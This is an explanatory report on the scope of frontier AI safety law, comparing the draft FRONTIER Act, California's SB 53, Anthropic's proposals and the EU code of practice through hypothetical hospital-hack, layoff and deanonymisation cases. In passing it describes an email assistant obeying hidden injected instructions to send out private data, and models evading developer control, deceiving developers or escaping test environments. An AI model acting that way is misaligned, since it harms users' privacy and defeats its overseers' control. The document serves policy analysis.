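# Whether frontier AI safety policy should cover cybersecurity, jobs and privacy, and how developed the proposals are

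## What frontier AI safety policy is and how its scope was set

Frontier AI safety policy consists of the laws, company commitments and government programmes that aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. Its duties fall mainly on the few companies that build those models. It focuses mainly on catastrophic harms, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes human control. People disagree about whether the same rules should also cover everyday cybercrime, lost jobs and exposed personal data. Researchers and governments set much of the current scope between 2023 and 2025 and recorded many of their reasons.

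A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day. Developers train it on a wide range of text, code and other data, and the same model can draft a contract, write software or answer questions about chemistry. The term usually excludes programs that do only one thing, even if they do it very well. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* excluded AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for that reason.

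The British paper defined the frontier by capability alone, as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's best. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) included danger in its definition, describing frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". A legislator who adopts this second definition also settles which harms count, a question that the capability definition leaves open.

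### How the rules pick out a developer

A legislator can't just write "the most capable models" into a statute, because a company needs to know whether the law covers it, preferably before it spends money on training. Most regimes so far have instead set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such thresholds measure capability only indirectly, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026)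 treats them as a proxy.

The method has practical advantages. Anderljung and colleagues, who themselves suggested a figure of 10²⁶, pointed out that the count is simple and objective, that developers can work it out in advance, and that anyone able to buy so much computing power can probably afford to comply. The burden also falls on few developers because, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out training runs of this size, and they do so only once or twice a year.

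But the count has become a worse measure of danger. Better algorithms draw more capability from the same number of operations, so each year more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The largest training runs also keep growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts their doubling time at about six months, and at that pace the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds equals about twenty months of growth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to two sources of capability beyond the initial training run: reinforcement learning, which is further training that rewards a model for success, and the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches a duty to computing power spent in use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier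 AI Policy*, concluded that training compute, if regulators use it at all, works best as an easy first filter for developers that deserve a closer look.

Thresholds based on company size serve a different purpose, which is to spare small firms duties they could not meet. California's Senate Bill 53 puts its main publishing duty on "large" frontier developers. Bommasani and colleagues were wary of the usual measures of company size. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shown that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic might seem small by headcount. A size test could also cover an old, large company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

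The choice of threshold reflects a view about which harm matters, and Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to identify the harm first and then choose a threshold to suit it. Tests of what a model can do suit a law against misuse. A count of users suits a law about the effects of wide adoption, and the EU AI Act lets its regulator consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. This choice bears directly on jobs and privacy. A cheap, moderately capable model used in every payroll system could affect workers more than the most capable model does, and a training threshold would not cover it.

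### What developers have to do

A developer inside the boundary typically has four duties. It tests its models for dangerous abilities before and after release. It publishes a safety framework, which explains how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. It also reports serious incidents and lets outsiders examine some of its work.

Frontier AI safety policy centres on frameworks in which companies make conditional promises. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability, which significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, must have adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which opens a new route with no ready precedent, must have them while it is still in development. METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety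 Policies* (2025). All twelve included deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, eleven included protection against theft of the model, and eight included conditions for halting development. These counts date from December 2025, and companies continue to revise their frameworks.

Part of this is now law. Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act calls for its signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

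Incident reporting and outside review are less settled. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that incident reporting start with a tightly defined set of harms, because wider systems in other fields have received more reports than they could handle. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found stable arrangements for incident reporting in fewer than 30% of them. Experts who commented on a draft of the California report called the field of independent evaluators immature and said it lacked standards. Two years earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had warned that a shallow audit may only produce false assurance.

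### From *Frontier AI Regulation* to the California report

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they were addressing one issue among many. They gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, determined users can get around the safeguards on a released model, and the model itself can spread through theft, imitation or open publication. All three are reasons to regulate the developer early. Their appendix says regulation of development should cover only "such serious harms that ex post remedies will be insufficient", meaning harms that courts or compensation could not adequately remedy afterwards.

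The paper's examples of dangerous abilities included offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, biological and chemical weapons, mass disinformation and the evasion of human control. The scope therefore covered cyberattacks from the start, at least the most severe ones. Unemployment and privacy were not on the list, but the paper called frontier regulation "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and urged prompt action on the risks of existing systems. Some of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which is a reason to read the choice of scope with care, though the paper also considered licences for developers and identified regulatory capture as a danger.

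The UK government took a broader scope that year in the paper it prepared for the first AI Safety Summit. The paper sorted risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and included a short section on labour markets under societal harms. That section reports that economists regard displacement as a risk, that IT, finance and law look most exposed and farming and mining least, and that the effects are uncertain and can still be influenced. It adds that new roles may roughly offset the lost ones. The section makes no proposals, and the paper states that it is not government policy. The paper gives cyberattacks a full section under misuse but mentions privacy only in passing, as something people lose through data breaches or the market power of a few AI companies.

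The range of harms narrowed again when governments and companies moved from discussion to promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's announcement, each agreed to publish a framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that line. Twenty-seven nations agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* uses help with biological and chemical weapons as its example. It is hard to see how such a threshold would work for wages, because a model's effect on employment depends on what thousands of employers do with it, while whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen is roughly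 a yes-or-no question.

In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests frontier models before release. The word "security" suggests weapons and hacking more than job losses, though a name is weak evidence of what the institute covers.

The plainest exclusion came that June, in California. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice. The final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, states that it does not cover "how AI impacts labor and the future of work", a subject some people had raised in comments on the draft. It also does not cover the environmental effects of data centres or the full range of ways to misuse AI.

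The report bases its scope on a reading of the governor's request as one for advice on frontier models. Strength of evidence does not explain why it leaves out privacy and jobs. The report adopts a summary from an international scientific review that lists privacy violations among the harms with clear and established evidence, and lists both large-scale effects on jobs and AI-enabled hacking among those where the evidence was unclear but growing. Ranking by strength of evidence in 2025 would have put privacy ahead of hacking, and jobs level with it. The governor's request is a good reason for the report to be narrow, but not much of an argument that a law should be.

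### Two questions

Debates about scope often confuse whether a problem deserves public policy with whether it belongs in the rules for frontier developers. A government could consider job loss the most serious effect of AI and still see no reason to mention it in a frontier safety law, because retraining and unemployment insurance work through employment offices and the tax system. Displaced workers need that help whether the model that took over their work required 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations to train.

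Critics also make the opposite mistake when they read the exclusion of a problem as a judgment that it is unimportant. Bommasani and colleagues point out that regulators can often deal with harms from AI under their existing powers. Even a broad definition of frontier risk need not impose the same duties for every risk. The World Internet Conference counts effects on employment among frontier risks, but it recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for harms that build up gradually. It reserves capability thresholds and testing before release for consequences that would be widespread and hard to reverse.

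Putting a problem in the rules for developers therefore requires a further reason specific to developers. They might control something nobody else controls, the harm might arrive too fast for any later remedy, or they might know more than anyone else. Bommasani and colleagues list the downstream effects of models among the subjects on which the industry discloses too little, so it could make sense to require developers to report on them even where a labour ministry or privacy regulator is responsible for the remedy. Responsibility for cybersecurity, jobs and privacy can probably be divided in this way.

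### Cybersecurity, economic impact and privacy

Cybersecurity is the closest of the three topics to existing policy, since ten of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared name cyber operations, attacks or weapons as a risk. It covers two separate problems. The first is attacks made with AI, in which a person, or a model acting by itself, uses the model's abilities to write convincing phishing messages, find flaws in software or break into a network. The second is securing AI companies' own systems to protect the models, above all their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model in private, remove its safeguards and, if it is good at hacking, use it for attacks. METR therefore treats cyber offence as a danger that companies test for, and the protection of weights as a safeguard against every severe risk, including biological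 weapons.

Economic impact means the effect of AI on employment, pay and how income is divided between workers and the owners of the technology. None of the twelve frameworks lists it. Unlike the usual subjects of safety policy, it can occur without criminal misuse or a failed safeguard. A customer can use the product lawfully, for its advertised purpose, and need fewer staff as a result. Testing a model for dangerous abilities would reveal little about how many people lose work this way or who gains.

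Privacy is at issue in the personal information used to train a model, in what users type into it, and in what a company or government can find out about people by using it. None of the frameworks lists privacy as a separate risk either, although it overlaps with cybersecurity. Anderljung and colleagues describe an email assistant that receives a message that looks harmless to the user but contains hidden instructions to send out the user's private data, which the assistant may follow. Security engineers would call this an attack on software, and a data protection authority would call it a breach. It can harm the user without causing a catastrophe, and the model doesn't have to be especially capable.

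## How legal definitions include some harms and exclude others

A frontier safety law covers a harm only if the harm fits the law's definition of the risk it regulates. That definition is usually a sentence or two long, and most of a developer's duties refer to it. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a good example. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. They had developed it as part of a larger draft, described in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), an entry on a legislation-tracking site, listed three sponsors from each party and showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

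The wording may still change. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text had not appeared by the end of that month. At that point the July text was the only complete version.

### The definition in the FRONTIER Act

The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm has to be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. It has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing one of these things:

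- giving help that is not publicly available with the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A harm has to pass all of these tests, so the definition excludes even an enormous harm if it happens gradually.

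Because the definition concerns a risk, a developer can have duties long before anyone gets hurt, and a failed attack may be enough to show that a covered risk exists. "Materially contribute" seems to allow for causes besides the model, but the bill does not set how large the model's share has to be, or define "single incident". Malware that is released once and spreads to 300 companies over a weekend looks like a single incident. If a gang instead attacked 300 companies separately over six years, a court would probably see 300 incidents, even if the total damage were the same.

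The bill defines property to include "tangible or intangible property" but not the loss of value of equity. A fall in a company's share price after a breach therefore doesn't count towards the $1 billion. Wages, revenue and profits don't appear in the definition.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. It excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form outside a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, so a lawful federal surveillance programme that used a frontier model would fall outside the definition whatever its effects.

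The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, which describes the July version of the bill, gives the thresholds as "50+" deaths or serious injuries and "$1B+" in property damage. The bill's text uses "more than" for both, so an incident that killed exactly 50 people would not meet the threshold.

### What a developer has to do about a covered risk

The bill's duties depend on the developer's size, and each tier adds to the duties of the tier below it. The bill counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including that of affiliated companies.

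| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Who belongs to it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework; an annual independent audit; registration; regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
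| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

A company would move up a tier only if it met both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory with wealthy investors but no products to sell would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, and would not have to publish a framework. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If smaller models came to match the abilities of today's largest ones, only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover their developers.

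The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The verification organisation judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Its standard is that the model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill does not define benefits. A developer could presumably count the money that customers save by employing fewer office staff. The wages those staff lose would not count against the model, because they are not part of a catastrophic risk. This may be an accident of drafting, but leaving a harm out of the definition can affect the verification organisation's judgement as well as what a company tests for.

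The bill's incident reporting rules cover somewhat more than its other provisions. A "critical safety incident" means any of four events: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, unauthorised access to a model's weights (or their alteration or theft), loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four require no harm. Its author, who is not a lawyer, reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of the isolated environment where its developer is testing it. The wider coverage does not help with privacy. A developer would have to report a thief who copied its model weights, but not one who copied only ten million users' conversations.

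The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, the Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding, and the developer can seek an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. A developer that disobeys an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with up to $1 million for breaching the reporting and verification duties.

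The reports and the emergency power depend on the same definition. If a legislator added job losses to it only to improve disclosure, the Secretary would also gain grounds to halt a model for displacing workers. A separate definition for a reporting duty would avoid that.

### How the other definitions differ

California's SB 53, Anthropic's two proposals and the European code of practice cover many of the same harms, but they differ in how they treat cyberattacks and harms their drafters did not foresee.

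| Definition | Developers covered | Size of harm | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control |
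| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same, except that cyber weapons are missing from the weapons list |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations, and either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | "Significant death, injury, or damage", in line with SB 53 | Biological weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; automated research that could worsen the other three |
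| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026, as press reports describe it | Not reported | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages | Biological weapons; cyberattack; evading the developer's controls |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | No fixed figure; a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; any other systemic risk the developer identifies |

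SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its definition uses most of the same wording as the federal bill's. The main difference is that its weapons clause covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not with cyber weapons. The definition covers cyberattacks only in its clause on models that act without meaningful human oversight. California's law also imposes lighter duties, with no required outside audit of a developer's framework. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours.

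Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published its Advanced AI Framework in June. The framework recommends rules to governments that Anthropic itself would have to follow. Some are stricter than the bill's. The training threshold is a tenth of the bill's, and every covered developer, whatever its size, would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. But developers would have longer to report incidents, 15 days instead of 72 hours. Much of the framework attaches duties to a category of risk, so a developer would have to test for offensive cyber ability and publish a summary of the results even if no billion-dollar attack was expected.

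The framework's fourth category, automated research and development, concerns AI doing the work of scientists and engineers. Anthropic includes such work only where it could speed up or amplify the biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks, so effects on employment alone don't qualify. An AI system that replaced half the staff of a drug company without making any of those risks worse would fall outside the category.

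The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October seems to list one fewer category. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, lists three risks: the creation or release of a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model evading its developer's controls. The article describes these as grounds for the government to block a model, so the draft's testing duties may cover more. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

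A company that sells AI to employers has an obvious interest in a definition that leaves out the effects of ordinary sales, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the legislators' bill leaves them out too.

The European code, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, is the most open of the five. Signatories have to assess the four named risks for every covered model. They also have to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. An appendix lists these areas and gives examples, including risks to privacy, personal data protection and economic security. A listed example counts as a systemic risk only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The developer makes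 that judgment first, and the European Commission's AI Office can challenge it.

### A cyberattack on hospitals

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write new malware, then releases it into a billing system that several hundred American hospitals share. The hospitals lose $1.2 billion: $200 million in repairing systems and restoring data, $100 million in ransoms, and $900 million in income from treatment they had to cancel. Fewer than 50 patients come to serious harm.

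This case easily meets most of the FRONTIER Act's tests, since there was one release, the model contributed materially, and the help it gave was not publicly available. The developer might argue that ransomware is not a "cyber weapon", a term the bill does not define, but that looks like the weaker argument. The result then depends on whether the $900 million counts as property damage. Without it, the property damage is at most $300 million, less than a third of what the definition requires.

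Whether lost income counts as property damage is uncertain. The argument for counting it relies on the bill's use of the word "intangible". A hospital's contracts with insurers are intangible property, so part of the cancelled income might count as damage to them. The bill also explicitly excludes falls in the value of equity, which may imply that it includes other financial losses. However, the bill requires damage to property or loss of it, and income that a hospital has not yet earned is closer to an expectation than to something it owns. American tort law generally treats purely financial loss separately from property damage. Congress can also include lost revenue explicitly, as it did in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which defines "loss" to include revenue lost because of an interruption of service. On balance, most of the $900 million probably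 doesn't count, but a court could decide otherwise. Adding one phrase to the bill would settle the question.

The developer would still have had to prepare for an attack like this one, because a foreseeable risk is enough. Software that can disable several hundred hospitals at once foreseeably threatens the lives of more than 50 patients, even if they were lucky this time. The doubt about lost income matters more for attacks that endanger nobody, such as one that stops a payment network or a chain of shops for a month.

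SB 53, by contrast, would not cover the attack, however large the losses. The gang chose the target and released the software, so the model did not act without human oversight, and help with a cyber weapon is not on the Californian list. If the gang had released an AI agent to choose its own victims, the attack would probably be covered, subject to the same argument about property. Much real hacking falls between these cases, with people setting a goal, checking in occasionally and approving some of the steps. The statute does not specify how much of this involvement counts as "meaningful" oversight.

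Anthropic's framework lists offensive cyber operations without any condition about oversight, so a developer would have to test for this ability in either case. But it also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, and a legislature that copied the Californian wording exactly would also copy the gap. CNA reports that the October draft sets a threshold of $1 billion in "damages", which in ordinary legal use can include lost profits. If the draft itself uses that word, the hospitals' $900 million would be more likely to count, but "damages" may only be a journalist's paraphrase. The European code sets no dollar threshold, and an attack that disables hundreds of hospitals is close to its description of cyber offence.

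### Two million office jobs

Suppose that over 18 months American employers dismiss two million office staff and use frontier models to do their work. If each worker earned $60,000 a year, together they would lose $120 billion a year in pay, 120 times the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Even so, the layoffs would be much further outside the definition than the hospital attack.

The case for treating lost wages as property is even weaker than for a hospital's lost income. Most American employees work at will, meaning that their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason, so they have little legal right to next year's salary. The loss would also come from decisions by thousands of employers, many using models from different developers, rather than from a single incident. The models write reports and process invoices under their customers' supervision. None of this is on the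 list, and replacing a worker is not murder, assault, extortion or theft.

The event would not qualify under the other threshold either. Unemployment could well make more than 50 of the two million people seriously ill, but those illnesses would not arise from a single incident, and the model would still not be doing anything the definition lists. Redefining property to include wages would fail for the same reasons. To cover the event, a legislator would have to change the type of damage, the single-incident test and the list of conduct, which would amount to writing a different law.

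SB 53 and both of Anthropic's proposals give the same result, because none of the risks they list covers a customer using the product as intended.

Only the European code might cover job loss on this scale. A signatory could conclude that the loss threatens economic security or society as a whole, but it would also have to show that the risk is specific to the most capable models. If a cheaper model below the training threshold could process the invoices as well, as seems likely for much office work, the risk would not meet that condition.

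### Ten million accounts

The last event is a privacy harm. A man with a grudge against an online forum gives its public posts to a frontier model. The model compares writing style and personal details with other sources and links ten million pseudonymous accounts to real names. He publishes the whole list at once. Some of the people listed have written about an illness, an abusive partner or their employer.

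This looks like a single incident, and the model clearly contributed to it. The exclusion for publicly accessible information might not protect the developer either, because the posts were public but the link between each account and a name was not. The event falls outside the FRONTIER Act's definition because of the type of damage and what the model was doing. To pass $1 billion, the loss would have to be worth just over $100 per account, which is not an unreasonable value for a person's anonymity. But a court would first have to accept that anonymity is property, which is far from the usual meaning of the word.

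Even if a court accepted that argument, nothing the model did is on the definition's list of conduct. The model didn't help with a weapon, and it stayed under its user's control. It read public posts, so there was no cyberattack, and exposing someone's name is not one of the four crimes. This part of the definition would exclude the event even if stalkers used the names to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

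If the model had broken into the forum's servers by itself to get the names, that would be an unsupervised cyberattack, and if it had then blackmailed the account holders without anyone directing it, that would be extortion. Either would meet the conduct requirement in both the federal bill and SB 53, though the harm would still have to reach one of the thresholds. Anthropic's framework makes a similar distinction, since a break-in is an offensive cyber operation and an inference from public posts is not. All three cover a privacy harm only when it results from something else they cover.

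The invented case is also an unusually strong candidate for inclusion, because one person exposed everybody on one day. Most privacy harm builds up through many small exposures, such as an employee pasting a confidential document into a chatbot or a model revealing an address to someone who asks. These exposures would also fail the single-incident test, however many people they affected in total.

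Under the European code the developer would at least have to consider the risk, since the appendix lists privacy and the protection of personal data among its examples. As before, the difficulty is whether the danger is specific to the most capable models. The risk might qualify if linking ten million accounts took a frontier model, but the developer could reasonably leave it off the list if last year's free model could do it overnight. Separately, the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents", which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Publishing the names would very probably break data protection law, so the developer might have to report the harm even if it never had to assess the risk beforehand.

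## The arguments for a narrow and a wide scope

Supporters and critics of a narrow scope disagree about what rules for frontier developers can achieve and whether other parts of government can handle the rest. Few supporters think the job losses and privacy harms that a narrow scope leaves out are trivial.

### Prevention and later correction

The main argument for a narrow scope is that duties that apply before a product's release should cover only severe and irreversible harm. Such duties delay useful products and burden companies that may never hurt anyone, so a government needs a special reason to impose them. It has one if the harm would be too large or too permanent for courts and compensation to put right. Most other harm leaves time for a remedy. For example, a regulator can fine a company after a data breach, and a government can support people who lose their jobs. Anderljung and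 colleagues reasoned this way in 2023.

But severity and permanence don't always go together. A hospital can usually restore its computer systems after an attack, at great expense. If a stranger links someone's real name to ten years of their anonymous posts about an illness, that person can't become anonymous again, and money is poor compensation. If permanence were the only criterion, there would be a stronger case for preventing the exposure of personal data than for preventing much cybercrime.

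Supporters of a narrow scope can answer that they require both conditions. That is coherent, but the size threshold then largely determines what the policy covers, and they have to justify the number. It isn't obvious that serious injuries to 51 people are worse than a permanent loss of anonymity for ten million.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, extend the case for correcting problems later in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change their procedures slowly even when the technology improves quickly. That would give people time to notice problems and fix them. They therefore prefer strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call resilience, to trying to stop dangerous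 capabilities from spreading.

They give phishing as one example. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters and browsers are better places to stop the fraud. They also argue that limiting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view partly supports each side. It leaves less for a frontier law to cover, because it places most defences away from the developer. But they also think that if AI is a normal technology, mass job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality and mass surveillance matter more than the catastrophes that frontier laws address. They would mostly use ordinary policy against these harms.

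How well resilience works depends on the harm. An engineer can update an email filter in an afternoon, but a new vaccine takes months at best, so the argument for relying on resilience is much stronger for phishing than for biological weapons. Resilience also depends on change being slow enough for people to correct problems as they arise.

Bad habits can form early even when change is slow. BIT (2025), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is partly a normal technology, and points out that the habits of a technology's first users can last. Its examples are the QWERTY keyboard and the norms on privacy and data sharing that early social media platforms set. Economists have long disputed whether the keyboard is worse than its rivals, but the social media example is more relevant. If people get used to telling chatbots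 about their health and their marriages before any rule exists, a later rule will have to undo both the habit and the businesses built on it.

### What a developer can test

A duty to test a model is useful only if the developer can run the test and act on the result. For weapons, the developer can do both. For example, it can ask the model for help with a pathogen, have specialists judge whether the answers are useful, and add safeguards if they are. No such test exists for unemployment, which depends on whether employers use the model to cut staff or to take on more work, whether customers buy more when prices fall, and where the displaced staff go next. Supporters of a narrow scope conclude that a duty to test for unemployment would produce little beyond paperwork.

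Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They write that safeguards in a model can reduce the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, while inequality and the concentration of power arise from the structure of markets. They say that developers' safety teams can't resolve these last two problems, and assign them to competition policy and labour protection.

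This is a good argument against requiring developers to predict how many people will lose their jobs, but it doesn't rule out other duties. A law could instead require a developer to publish which kinds of office work a new model does well.

The argument also fails to exclude privacy. A developer can test whether a model repeats personal details from its training data or can identify who wrote pseudonymous posts, and can train it to refuse such requests. Refusals would sometimes stop legitimate work, because the skill that identifies a forum user can also help a historian identify who wrote an unsigned letter. Hacking presents the same difficulty, since an attacker and the engineer who repairs the software both need to find the flaw. Anyone who accepts testing for cyber offence despite this difficulty needs another reason to reject testing for privacy.

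### Existing agencies and the speed of the law

One argument for a narrow scope is that governments already have labour ministries, privacy regulators and courts, with legal powers and staff who know the subject. On this view, a frontier law should not cover jobs and privacy, because a second regulator would duplicate the work of these bodies and might contradict it. Bommasani and colleagues' discussion of existing powers supports the first part of the argument.

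An agency may have the legal power to act but be unable to use it. A privacy regulator, for example, may have authority over a chatbot company but no engineers who can examine the chatbot. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so existing law gives Americans much less privacy protection than it gives Germans. An employment office can retrain dismissed workers but has no power over how fast employers automate.

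Supporters of a wide scope add that existing law may be too slow. New models appear every few months, while investigations, appeals and changes to regulations can take years. By the time a court rules against a practice, most of an industry may have adopted it. They conclude that rules have to apply to developers earlier.

A new regulator isn't necessarily faster than an old one. A legislature has to create it, and it has to hire staff and write rules before it can enforce them. Lawmakers have already delayed parts of the EU AI Act. Giving an existing privacy authority more money and a few good engineers might well help people sooner. The argument from speed is strongest for safeguards that have to be in place before a model is released, because the developer still controls every copy then and can change the model before anyone depends on it.

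### Scarce expertise and political misuse

Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and a regulator that covers many subjects will have less of their time for each. Bommasani and colleagues want incident reporting to start narrow for a similar reason. As a sign of the shortage, the legal scholar Noam Kolt noted soon after the release of ChatGPT that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. That figure is now several years old, but the share would have to have risen a great deal for this expertise to be plentiful.

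A regulator that took on jobs and privacy would mostly need labour economists and privacy lawyers, rather than the scientists who test whether models can help with pathogens. Widening its mandate would therefore strain its budget and senior officials' attention more than its supply of laboratory experts. This should also worry supporters of a wide scope, because an agency responsible for both cyberattacks and employment might drop its work on employment whenever a large attack was in the news.

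Another objection to a wide scope is that governments could misuse it for political ends. The more grounds an official has for acting against a model, the easier it is to find a pretext. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, and OpenAI replaced it as the US military's supplier of AI for classified systems (Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* mentions the dispute in passing). An administration in such a dispute might welcome the power to halt a company's model for "harm to society".

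Broad mandates are also prone to political editing. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the US standards agency, NIST, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. If one document covers both partisan and nonpartisan subjects, a change of government can reopen the whole document to revision.

The danger of abuse depends at least as much on a regulator's powers as on the subjects it covers. An official who can halt a model has far more to threaten a company with than one who can only demand a report. This is true even under a law that covers only catastrophes, because somebody has to decide what counts as "imminent". A legislature could therefore give a regulator strong powers over a short list of harms and only reporting powers over a longer one.

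### Harm that accumulates

The most ambitious argument for a wide scope is that catastrophes can develop gradually. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), separates "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken institutions and make each other worse, until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

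Her scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and the loss of rights, so cyberattacks, job losses and privacy harm are parts of a single process. Suppose that years of surveillance and fake content have destroyed people's trust in their government, and that unemployment has cut its tax revenue. If someone then attacks the power grid, the government can't pay for repairs and nobody believes what it says. Under a law that counts the damage from each incident separately, only the last incident would be large enough to matter.

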